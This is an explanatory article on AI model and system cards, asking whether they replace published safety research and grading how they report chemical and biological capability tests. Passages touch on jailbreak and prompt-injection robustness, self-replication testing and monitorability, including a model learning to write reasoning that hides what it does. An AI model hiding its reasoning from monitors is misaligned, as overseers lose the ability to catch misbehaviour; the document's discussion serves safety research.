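# System cards and model cards as a substitute for published AI safety research

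## What model cards and system cards are

A model card is a document that describes what one AI model was built for, how it performed in tests and where it falls short. A system card covers a model together with the safeguards and controls around it, such as filters, access rules and monitoring. Developers usually publish either kind when they release a model. A group of researchers, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in 2018 as a page or two of facts for people choosing a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and other makers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) have since expanded it into a long safety report that includes results on biological weapons, cyberattacks and deception. The same companies now publish fewer research papers, which leaves cards as a main public source on how they test and restrain their models. Some governments have also begun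 to require such documents by law.

### The 2018 proposal

Electronic parts come with datasheets that describe how they behave under different conditions. Machine-learning models had nothing comparable in 2018, although people already used them in hiring, medicine and policing. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) that biases tended to surface only after release, when the people they harmed complained. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition could not detect her face, and she later documented the unequal error rates of such systems with other researchers.

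The proposed card had nine headings. "Model details" gives the developer, date, version, type and licence. "Intended use" includes uses that the developer rules out. "Factors" lists whatever might change performance, such as the people in a picture, the camera or the lighting. "Metrics" lists what the developer measured, "evaluation data" and "training data" describe the data used, and "quantitative analyses" gives the results. The last two headings are "ethical considerations" and "caveats and recommendations".

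The results are the most important part of a model card, because a single accuracy figure can hide a failure on one group. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted developers to report scores by group and by combinations of groups, such as age and sex together, with confidence intervals where possible. Their sample card for a smile detector shows that it missed men's smiles more often than women's. When it labelled an older man as smiling, it was also wrong much more often than for other groups.

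A second sample card compared two versions of a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. The testers created test sentences by inserting different identity words into templates. Version 1 did badly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 treated the identity words more equally. Mitchell and colleagues concluded from this that every new release of a model needs a new card.

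"Model Cards for Model Reporting" lists seven kinds of reader: machine-learning practitioners, rival model developers, software developers building on the model, policymakers, organisations thinking of adopting it, people with some knowledge of machine learning, and people affected by the model, who might use the card to seek a remedy. Rival developers were expected to compare results and make decisions about training their own models, rather than repeat the work. The paper did go some way towards allowing replication by asking for evaluation datasets that third parties could use themselves, but it let companies keep their training data and techniques secret.

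Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who write it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended using outside audits and adversarial testing as well.

### From the model to the system

Model cards became widely used, especially on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can share a model. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 of them and found that having a card had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. By then there were web tools for writing cards and school lessons about them. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reported that the site had more than 1.7 million models by mid-2025 and that over half of its repositories still had incomplete documentation.

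Developers also varied in how much they disclosed under the shared headings. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, compares several cards. Meta's card for its language model LLaMA gave the percentage of training data from each source, to the nearest half point. For the successor, Llama 2, Meta said little more than that the data was public and did not come from its own products.

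In February 2022, Meta researchers proposed system cards, which would describe all the models and ordinary software that together do a job, rather than a single model. They argued that a model rarely works alone. The same image classifier can flag harmful posts in one product and recommend holiday photos in another, and a reader learns little about either product from a card about the classifier. According to Sidhpurwala and colleagues, Meta went on to publish 22 system cards, mostly about how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see.

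OpenAI applied the idea to generative models. In April 2022 it published a document on the risks and limits of its image generator DALL·E 2, in which it treated prompt filters, restricted access and monitoring for abuse as part of the system. It later defended this approach to NTIA, arguing that a system's effects depend on the model and also on who uses it, for what, and under which restrictions.

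Today's cards for frontier models descend more directly from the GPT-4 System Card of March 2023 than from the 2018 template. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave so that the developer learns of its weaknesses before malicious users do. The card also covers a question that the 2018 template has no heading for, which is whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested this and found in early trials that GPT-4 could not.

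### Thresholds and dangerous capabilities

Such tests became routine once companies tied them to release decisions. OpenAI adopted its first safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, on 18 December 2023. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, summarises the policy as limiting a model's development or deployment according to its level of risk.

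A dangerous-capability evaluation assesses whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, or cause it by acting on its own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Evaluators cannot test for such an event directly, so they test for skills that would contribute to it, such as planning laboratory work on a pathogen or breaking into a computer network.

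A capability threshold is the level of skill at which the framework requires stronger protection. OpenAI now uses two, High and Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in that family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but none as High in AI self-improvement. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra became OpenAI's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that this means Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. At the Critical level, the framework requires safeguards even when only OpenAI's own staff use the model.

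A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, using a separate program to screen conversations for misuse, or limiting access to vetted customers.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through better prompts, more attempts, extra tools or further training. It matters because a low score can result from either a weak model or inadequate elicitation. For the GPT-5.6 update it published in August 2026, OpenAI ran capability tests at maximum reasoning effort, to find the upper limit of what its models could do. It ran tests of everyday safety, such as how the models handle disallowed content, at the lowest effort setting, because most people's conversations use that setting. Two scores in one card can therefore describe the same model under quite different conditions.

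The newest large part of the cards covers tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends when it has the chance to do otherwise. OpenAI's Astra card has long chapters on alignment and on monitorability, which is how well people can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. These chapters include sections on tests by two outside bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

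### Why the two labels have blurred

In principle, a model card describes a model, and a system card describes the whole system built around it, but companies do not apply the distinction consistently. According to the survey by Sidhpurwala and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their frontier models, Google mostly publishes model cards, and Microsoft issues "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose. The list of releases on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page includes a model card, several system cards, addenda to system cards and an "update". Readers also mix the terms. In *GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, publishing as thezvi, used "system card" in a headline and called the same document a model card two sentences later.

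One reason people confuse the two terms is that a frontier card usually describes both the model and the system around it. OpenAI ran most of the content-safety tests in the Astra card with the surrounding safeguards switched off, to see whether the model behaves acceptably by itself, but it ran the tests for users under 18 with the protections for teenagers in place. Readers can't tell from a card's title what a score covers, so they have to check the individual test. From here on, "card" means either kind.

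Cards now also change after publication. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three days in its first month, partly to correct health scores that a faulty test setup had distorted. It also added appendices on two more models and on a line of always-on agents that run on Astra.

### Inside a current card

Those two further models, Sol and Luna, soon received a document of their own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, has a contents page that is typical of the company's recent cards. Many of its headings also appear in the Astra card, where OpenAI explains the tests behind them. The main parts are these:

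- Model data and training: what kind of material the developer trained on and how it filtered it. The Astra card deals with this in a few paragraphs and names no dataset.
- Safe completions: how often the model stays within OpenAI's content rules in difficult conversations, with separate tests for users under 18 and for requests that combine text and images.
- Robustness: how well the model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its refusal training, and prompt injection, in which hostile instructions (hidden in a web page, for example) try to redirect it.
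- Health: the quality of its answers to medical questions, and its conduct in conversations about mental health, some of them with simulated users who put it under pressure.
- Hallucinations: how often it states falsehoods, tested on cases that users had flagged.
- Alignment: whether it keeps to restrictions, heeds warnings and respects an automatic reviewer, and whether it is honest with the user when an obstacle stops its work or a search tool breaks.

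Scores under these headings need careful interpretation. OpenAI built its main content-safety test from cases that earlier models had handled badly, so error rates are far higher than in ordinary use. The jailbreak results depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. In one test in the Astra card, an attacker adapts its approach throughout a conversation, and the model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If the attempts were independent and the model withstood each with probability *p*, it would pass with probability *p*ⁿ. A model that resists 99% of single attempts would withstand a hundred only about 37% of the time. For prompt injection, OpenAI instead reports an average over single queries, 99.79% for indirect attacks on Astra, which is not comparable to the jailbreak curve.

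OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, presents its dangerous-capability results near the front, under the name "preparedness". It has separate groups of tests for High biological, Critical biological, Critical cybersecurity and High self-improvement capability. The next part covers safeguards and begins with threat modelling, which means working out who might misuse the model and how.

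### The card and its neighbours

Four other kinds of document cover some of the same ground.

| Document | What it contains | Author | Main readers | Review before publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Test results and safeguards for one release | The developer, often drawing on outside testers | Users, customers, researchers, officials | Inside the company |
| Safety framework | Rules for testing and release | The developer | Its own staff, and outsiders who want to hold it to the rules | Inside the company |
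| Technical report | How a model was built and what it can do | The developer's researchers | Engineers and researchers | Inside the company |
| Risk report | The overall risk from a developer's models | The developer | Officials, researchers, the public | Inside the company, sometimes with an outside reviewer |
| Research paper | A method or finding, with the evidence for it | Researchers at companies, universities or elsewhere | Other researchers | Independent referees, if a journal or conference accepts it |

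Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, judges how much risk remains, and advises the leadership on whether to release the model. The people who review the evidence therefore work for the company that wants to sell the model. OpenAI has promised to publish its preparedness findings with each frontier release, and it does so in the cards.

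Technical reports overlap heavily with cards. OpenAI, for example, published the GPT-4 card as part of its technical report on the model. These reports have also become less technical. NTIA noted that OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size, the computing power used, the make-up of its data or its training method in the report.

Outside referees review a research paper before it is accepted, and they can demand a missing detail or reject the work. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* passed such a review before Mitchell and colleagues presented it at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. No one has the referees' power over a card. Outside testers such as Apollo Research do valuable work examining the model, but they do not referee the rest of the document. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that the public information on frontier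 models rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, and rarely lets a reader tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

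## What a card would have to contain to replace published research

People who treat cards as a replacement for safety papers rely on an argument with three premises:

1. Frontier developers publish less research than they used to.
2. Their cards contain the safety knowledge that the missing papers would have contained.
3. Other people can use that knowledge in the form a card gives it.

The argument needs all three claims to be true. If companies still publish their safety papers, cards are a useful addition, but nobody has to depend on them. If the cards leave out what the papers would have explained, that knowledge stays inside the company. A card can also be completely accurate but contain nothing another team could act on. The claim about publishing is the easiest to check because several people have counted papers, although their counts are less precise than they look.

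### Do the companies publish less?

For about a decade, big technology companies hired academics with the promise that they could keep publishing. But after the release of ChatGPT, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, the top AI firms began asking employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) has the best count. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Each institution is credited with its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. Google DeepMind had 969 papers, Microsoft 369, Meta and OpenAI 64 each, and Anthropic 62. Meta's figure is probably too low, because the researchers did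 not search its website as they did OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that output fell between 2023 and 2024 across the organizations they studied, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may be withholding papers for competitive reasons, and also that it has changed from a pure research lab into the developer of Gemini, Google's main AI model. Their count leaves out system cards, so it would fall whether a company moved a finding from a paper to a card or didn't publish it at all.

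According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. Even a company that kept its output steady would have ended the decade with a much smaller share of the literature.

The most detailed report of a deliberate change concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025, seven current and former research scientists told the Financial Times about tougher vetting and more bureaucracy before publication. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share ideas that competitors could exploit, or results that made Gemini look worse than other models.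 Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, a summary of the same report, adds that DeepMind held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. This is relevant to safety because studies of a model's weaknesses are often safety papers.

The Information reported in 2025 that Meta's Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Research lab (FAIR) would have to put its work through an extra review before publishing it. Meta wanted the lab to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. Yann LeCun, who co-founded the lab, was upset enough to talk of resigning as its chief scientist. A Meta spokesperson quoted in heise's *FAIR* denied that the company had prevented researchers from publishing.

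The complaints about OpenAI mostly concern economics. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises a Wired report that the company had grown "more guarded" about negative findings from its economic research team, such as data on the jobs AI might replace, and that at least two employees had left over it. OpenAI replied, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, that the team helps the public understand possible disruptions as well as benefits. eWeek also reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, said when he left in October 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. These accounts mention neither a technical safety paper that OpenAI blocked nor a comparable rule at Anthropic.

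By June 2026, The Information was reporting a general move by frontier companies to release less research. Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, had responded by urging academics to stay out of big technology companies and publish openly.

### Safety papers

A rule against helping competitors restricts capabilities research the most, since that is work on making models more capable. A company usually loses less by publishing safety research, and may improve its reputation. The total number of papers could therefore fall while the number of safety papers stays the same.

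Strauss and colleagues classed 383 of the companies' 2,157 papers as work on safety and reliability. After they adjusted for authorship, this work made up 16% of the companies' research, compared with 12% at the universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for it than any of the six universities did.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) used a narrower definition in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 that described technical work on building systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or be useful for large-scale misuse. An earlier version of their study wrongly excluded some papers because of faulty code.

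Finke's *How much of AI labs research is safety* tracks the safety share of company publications over time, using a language model to classify 378 blog posts and papers from their titles. The share rose at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell at Anthropic. A reader then pointed out that Finke had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and listed fifteen posts that appear only there. Another objected that the companies publish little of their work on frontier capabilities, so safety's share of their publications is a poor guide to its share of their work. Finke also mentions hearing from safety researchers at Google DeepMind that getting permission to publish is now harder. This is second-hand, but it suggests that the restrictions reach safety work too.

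The main machine-learning conferences accept far more safety papers than they did in 2022, though most of the growth comes from researchers outside the companies. There is fairly good evidence that the companies publish less capabilities research than they used to. Counts of their safety papers do not show a decline, but those counts end in 2024 or 2025, before the long cards of 2026.

The subjects of the papers matter as much as their number. Of the 80 that Delaney and colleagues found, 31 were about training models on human feedback, 19 were about interpretability (the attempt to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings), and only nine were about safety evaluations. Strauss and colleagues found just four papers on moderation and filtering in their whole collection, which included university research. Yet dangerous-capability tests and misuse filters take up much of a modern card.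 Companies never published much on these subjects, so a card may well be the first public account of a given test or filter. The fairest comparison is then with the paper the developer could have written about it, whether or not it would have.

OpenAI, at least, now deliberately puts some research into its cards, according to its survey response for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine companies. The research concerns monitorability. One update reported that OpenAI had accidentally graded the written reasoning of some models during training and later released those models. Such grading is risky because a model can learn to write reasoning that scores well but hides what it is doing. OpenAI fixed the faulty reward process and found no clear evidence of damage. The warning could help any developer that trains reasoning models.

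### Interpreting, repeating and adopting

Readers can make use of a safety finding at three levels:

- **Interpret the result.** The reader knows what the developer measured and under which conditions, and can tell whether the number is good or bad.
- **Repeat the test.** Another competent team can run it, on the same model or on its own, and get an answer that it can fairly compare with the original.
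- **Adopt the method.** The team can build the test or safeguard into its own work, and knows when it will fail.

A team does not always have to take these steps in order. A developer that reads about OpenAI's grading mistake can check its own training for the same fault without repeating any of OpenAI's tests. But more often, a team that wants to adopt a method will first want to see it work.

What readers can do depends on what the developer publishes, and cards mix four kinds of material.

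| Material | Examples | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Scores, error rates, failures found | Interpret them, if the developer also gives the test conditions |
| Methods | How testers chose the tasks, elicited the model's abilities and graded the answers | Interpret the results properly, and repeat the test approximately |
| Artefacts | Prompts, code, data, grading instructions | Repeat the test closely |
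| Reasons | Why the developer chose this design, what it tried and dropped, where it expects trouble | Adopt the method, given a good description of it |

STREAM, a reporting standard for dangerous-capability tests, lists details that developers should report to help readers interpret the results. The reasons behind design decisions are harder to put on a checklist. For example, a developer might have tried four filter designs and rejected three, one because it slowed the product down and two because attackers beat them within a day. Knowing this could save another company months, but none of it would show in the final design's score.

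Publishing prompts that reliably extract dangerous advice can help attackers as well as testers. Publishing a test can also make it less useful, because later models may train on the questions. Strauss and colleagues consider it almost certain that the next model will have seen the data in such benchmarks. A developer may therefore have good reasons to keep its prompts private, but outsiders then cannot repeat the test exactly. The developer could instead publish a few harmless samples and explain how it wrote the rest, so that another team could build a similar test.

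### A filter that blocks 97% of harmful requests

Suppose a developer claims in a card that its misuse filter blocks 97% of harmful requests, based on a test in which the filter stopped 485 of 500 prompts. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.97 × 0.03/500), or about 0.76 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% sampling margin of about 1.5 points. If the 500 prompts were a random sample of the harmful requests the filter will meet, its true rate is probably between 95.5% and 98.5%.

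The margin accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, not for any difference between the developer's prompts and what real attackers send. Suppose 400 of the prompts were blunt requests, of which the filter stopped 396, and the other 100 were disguised as fiction or schoolwork, of which it stopped 89. The overall figure is still 97%. But people who mean harm soon learn to disguise their requests, and the filter stopped only 89% of those, with a margin of about six points because the testers tried only 100.

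The figure also doesn't show how hard the testers tried. If they sent each request once, they measured how well the filter stops someone who gives up after one refusal. As with jailbreak tests, the risk grows with every attempt. An attacker who tried 20 independent wordings would have about a 46% chance of success. Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance could be higher, because an attacker learns from each refusal, or lower, because some requests may fail however they are worded.

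A card would also have to report how often the filter blocks harmless requests, because a filter that blocked everything would score 100% on this test. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which one in a thousand is harmful, and the filter stops 970 of the 1,000 harmful requests. If it also stops 1% of the harmless ones, it blocks 9,990 legitimate requests, about 91% of everything it blocks. Halving that error rate might be worth a slightly lower score on harmful requests, but a reader who sees only the 97% score cannot judge that tradeoff.

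To interpret the 97%, a reader needs to know where the prompts came from, how many attempts the testers made, and how often the filter blocked harmless requests. To repeat the test, another team also needs the prompts or a recipe for similar ones, the rule for deciding what counts as blocked, and a way to test the filter separately from the model. Outsiders can rarely test the filter separately, because someone who sends a harmful prompt to a public product usually can't tell whether the filter blocked it or the model refused.

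A rival that wanted to adopt the filter would also want to know how the developer trained it, why the developer set the blocking threshold where it did, what the filter costs to run, and which attacks still get past it.

### Why a developer would share this, or keep it back

Delaney and colleagues list three business reasons for a company to do safety research. A good reputation for safety attracts staff and customers, and limits the damage if one of the company's models contributes to a disaster. Research can also help the company comply with regulation and make its product more useful. Only reputation gives a company much reason to publish, because it can satisfy a regulator with a confidential report and improve its product in private.

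Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that if companies exchanged safety methods, good techniques would spread faster, fewer teams would duplicate each other's work and the weakest companies would improve. If they told each other about accidents and near misses, they could avoid repeating them. Common technical standards would make their results comparable. Sharing is also in each developer's own interest, since a serious accident at one company could bring distrust and hasty regulation on all of them. But a developer can get most of these benefits by reading what others publish while keeping its own methods private, and if every company does this, little gets shared.

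Commercial rivalry is the most obvious reason for a company to withhold safety research, which often makes models more capable. Delaney and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones people prefer. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it turned out to make chatbots much more helpful. A company that publishes a similar technique today may help its competitors improve their products.

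Security is another reason not to publish, though it matters more for some subjects than others. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability fairly safe to publish, whereas some work on resisting attacks could teach attackers how to defeat the defences. They also mention that companies may not want to write a paper. Cards help with this because staff have to write one for a major release anyway and can add a few paragraphs on a new method with little extra work.

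Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have an economic incentive not to publicise results that could hurt sales or invite regulation, and that detailed records of how people use a model could expose a company to lawsuits. A developer that acts on this incentive will publish the tests its model passed more readily than the ones it failed.

Competition law complicates private exchanges between companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead thinks that an agreement between developers to pause risky work could violate it, and that exchanging commercially sensitive information may also raise concerns. Even a mistaken fear of prosecution can deter companies from cooperating, and Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify what they allow. However, Section 1 applies only to agreements, and a company that publishes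 a safety method on its own initiative has not made one. A public card should therefore be a legally safer way to share a method than a private arrangement with a competitor.

Companies do share some information privately. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members share information under an agreement. Felstead notes that very few details of this agreement are public. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own internal tests on each other's public models and published what they found. Rivals may therefore learn of a method that never appears in a card, while universities, smaller developers and the public do not.

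These incentives affect the four kinds of material differently. Good results attract customers and reveal little, so a developer has good reason to publish them. Publishing its prompts and code might help attackers. Its reasons, including which designs failed, would save a competitor the most work, so a company under commercial pressure is likely to guard them most closely.

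## How cards report tests for dangerous capabilities

Biology and chemistry tests are useful for checking how much developers disclose about their methods. Many leading companies have promised to run them, several use the same question sets, and researchers have written a standard for reporting the results.

### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out what a developer should report about a chemical or biological benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers can give to any model. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories. One of its precedents was CONSORT, a shared checklist for reporting clinical trials. Twenty-three experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies commented on the standard before publication.

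| Category | Criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger and the skill that the test is about; which scores would show that the model has or lacks that skill; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions; the answer format; who wrote the answer key and how they checked it. For human graders: who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed. For an automatic grader: the model, its instructions and any check on its accuracy |
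| Elicitation | 3 | The exact version of the model; which safeguards were on; the prompts, tools and computing resources |
| Performance | 3 | Average or best scores; the margin of error and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | For a human comparison: who took part, how they scored and under what conditions. Otherwise: why there is none, and what readers can compare the score with instead |
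| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk; what results would have changed it; a forecast for the next few months; how long staff had to consider the results; any disagreements |

Some of these criteria are alternatives, because a test normally has either human or automatic graders, and a developer either compares the model with people or doesn't. At most 23 criteria therefore apply to a typical test. Meeting a criterion's minimum earns half a point, and giving further details earns a full point. For the margin of error, the minimum is a labelled confidence interval, and a full point also requires the number of test runs.

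The threat-relevance criteria exist because a score means little to readers who don't know which danger the test covers. A test of whether a model can help a beginner grow a known virus gives little evidence of whether it can help an expert design a new one. Readers also need to know what a score could prove. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a multiple-choice test on which science graduates score 60%. Answering such questions is much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, while one that scores above 60% may or may not have it and needs further tests.

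Nine criteria cover how testers built and graded the test, since many small choices can change a score. Scores on a short test depend a lot on chance, and answer keys contain mistakes. Automatic graders, which are language models, sometimes give higher marks to models from their own family.

Elicitation, or how fully testers draw out a model's abilities, is hard to judge from outside. A model that refuses to answer dangerous questions gets a low score, even though someone who got around the refusals might get real help from it. Testers therefore often use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer everything. But that training can make the model worse at the task. On two chemical and biological tests of an earlier OpenAI model, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without.

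The criteria on performance and baselines matter most in combination. In another invented example, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% when testers give it extra software and more computing resources and count the best of five attempts. If experts averaged 62% on the same test, the first result would put the model well below them and the second slightly above. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to give the human participants a fair test. People who are short of time or have no reason to try hard will score badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Comparing a model only with its predecessors can make it look safer than it is, because each new model may look like a small step while the whole series becomes dangerous.

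The last category is the developer's reasoning from test scores to a release decision. Readers can judge that decision better if they know which results would have changed it, and whether the developer wrote this down before testing. Otherwise, the developer could change its criteria after seeing the scores.

STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a badly designed test if it described the test completely. The information must also be in the card itself. A card that cites the paper behind a benchmark gets no credit for details in that paper. McCaslin and colleagues say that a card which misses any applicable criterion doesn't contain enough for independent scrutiny. That seems too strict, because a reader can scrutinise a test without the developer's forecast for its next model.

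### Three cards from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to OpenAI's card for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They limited themselves to three cards, one per company, from companies that had publicly promised to test for chemical and biological risks. They chose cards that were already among the most detailed, and left out companies that had published no card for their main model or had written too little about these tests to grade. The results therefore describe the top of the industry at the time. (Google was also late with documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a matter for the section on late and missing cards.)

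For most tests, two of the three researchers graded each criterion separately and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, by consensus where they could and occasionally by majority vote. They sent the results to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising the grades. Because time was short, only one researcher graded the Gemini card in the first round, but all three discussed it afterwards.

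Every chemical and biological benchmark in the three cards was graded against 23 criteria. Eight criteria were fully met by at least one benchmark, another eight were only partly met by any benchmark, and seven were not met at all. A developer that copied the best existing example for each criterion would therefore have at least partly met more than two-thirds of the criteria, but no single benchmark came close to that.

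| Card | Published | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 16 April 2025 | ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| OpenAI o3 | 16 April 2025 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude 4 | 22 May 2025 | Part of LAB-Bench (the card's best result) | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 June 2025 | Virology and weapons-knowledge tests (the card's best results) | 5 of 19 (26%) |

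The two o3 results show how uneven one card can be. For ProtocolQA, a test about faulty laboratory instructions, OpenAI (2025) rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones, which it said made the test harder and more realistic. It gave the same test to 19 scientists with PhDs and at least a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus answers scored 54%. None of the models reached 54%, and only a helpful-only version of o3 with web access beat 42%. OpenAI also warned that models might have learned answers during training from any online discussion of the original questions.

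The long-form biorisk questions cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release. OpenAI reported that it wrote them with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific and used an earlier OpenAI model to grade the answers automatically. It checked the grader against "a trusted biosecurity expert". But the description doesn't say how many questions there were or how well the grader and the expert agreed. A measure of that agreement would have been useful because the grader came from the same family as the models it marked.

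The seven criteria that no test met include three that matter a great deal to readers. None of the cards gave a sample question, described elicitation in enough detail, or clearly stated which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

All three graders had helped to write STREAM, so they were judging the cards by their own idea of good reporting, and they accept that others could reasonably give different grades. The companies had also written the cards before STREAM existed. The grades leave out expert red teaming and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. They therefore exclude a controlled trial of help with acquiring biological weapons that Anthropic ran for the Claude 4 card. The finding that cards lacked certain details is still reliable, because anyone can check, for example, whether a card has a sample question.

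### How an easier format hid an improvement

All three cards included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote the questions, which ask how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI gave its models 350 of them as single-answer multiple-choice questions. Reed and colleagues report that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. The human average was 40%, which even the older GPT-4o beat. A reader of OpenAI's card would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work.

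SecureBio later published its recommended format, in which a model must identify the full set of correct answers to each question. When it tested the two models this way, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

In the single-answer format, a model can get the mark by identifying the one right option or ruling out the rest, but in the recommended format it has to judge every option correctly. If a question has five statements and a model judges each one correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, it gets the whole question right with probability *q*⁵. A model with *q* = 0.81 would score about 35%, and a model with *q* = 0.85 about 44%, so a four-point gain on single statements can become a nine-point gain in the score, though real questions may not fit these assumptions. Guessing gives a model a 20% chance of choosing the one right option out of five, but only about a 3% chance of getting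 five true-or-false judgements right.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may be saturated, leaving o3 little room to show an improvement. Chance may also have contributed, since a score of 59% on 350 questions has a sampling margin of about five points in either direction, and two models of somewhat different ability could easily tie. OpenAI gave no labelled confidence interval for this test. Elsewhere in the card, it explained how it calculated its intervals and warned that they mainly captured variation between repeated attempts at the same questions. Such intervals can be too narrow when a test has few questions. The comparison between the formats is also imperfect, because OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

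SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so OpenAI could not have followed it, and OpenAI did name the format it used. A sentence on what the easier format might miss would have kept readers from treating the tie as evidence that o3 had not improved. OpenAI gave that kind of explanation for ProtocolQA in the same card.

### Missing baselines and unseen questions

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Its chart showed that the new model did somewhat better than its predecessors on each of six tests, but readers could learn little from this about whether the model was good enough to be dangerous. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from published papers to the chart. Gemini beat the experts on three of the tests, and its scores on the other three were plausibly within the margin of error of theirs.

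One of those comparisons overstates how well Gemini did against the experts, because they took the virology test in a harder format than Gemini did. Google could still have found the same scores and added a note about the difference. Its entry for that test included labelled confidence intervals, which the other two cards lacked, but left out the human scores that they reported. Together, the three companies had already published most of what one good entry would need.

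Cards need to explain the human scores they use for comparison. OpenAI also tested o3 on tacit knowledge, the kind that people usually learn from colleagues or by doing the work. Nearly all of OpenAI's models beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. If a card gave only one of these human scores, readers' impression of the models would depend on which one it gave.

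For Claude 4, Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and particular steps in making them. Reed and colleagues point out that readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall or reasoning and planning, or whether a broad summary could earn a mark. A high score would be much more worrying if the questions called for detailed technical planning. The small number of questions also makes the score imprecise. Each one is worth three percentage points, and a score near 50% would have a sampling margin of about 17 points either way.

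A single sample question would have shown readers what kind of task the model faced and roughly how hard it was.

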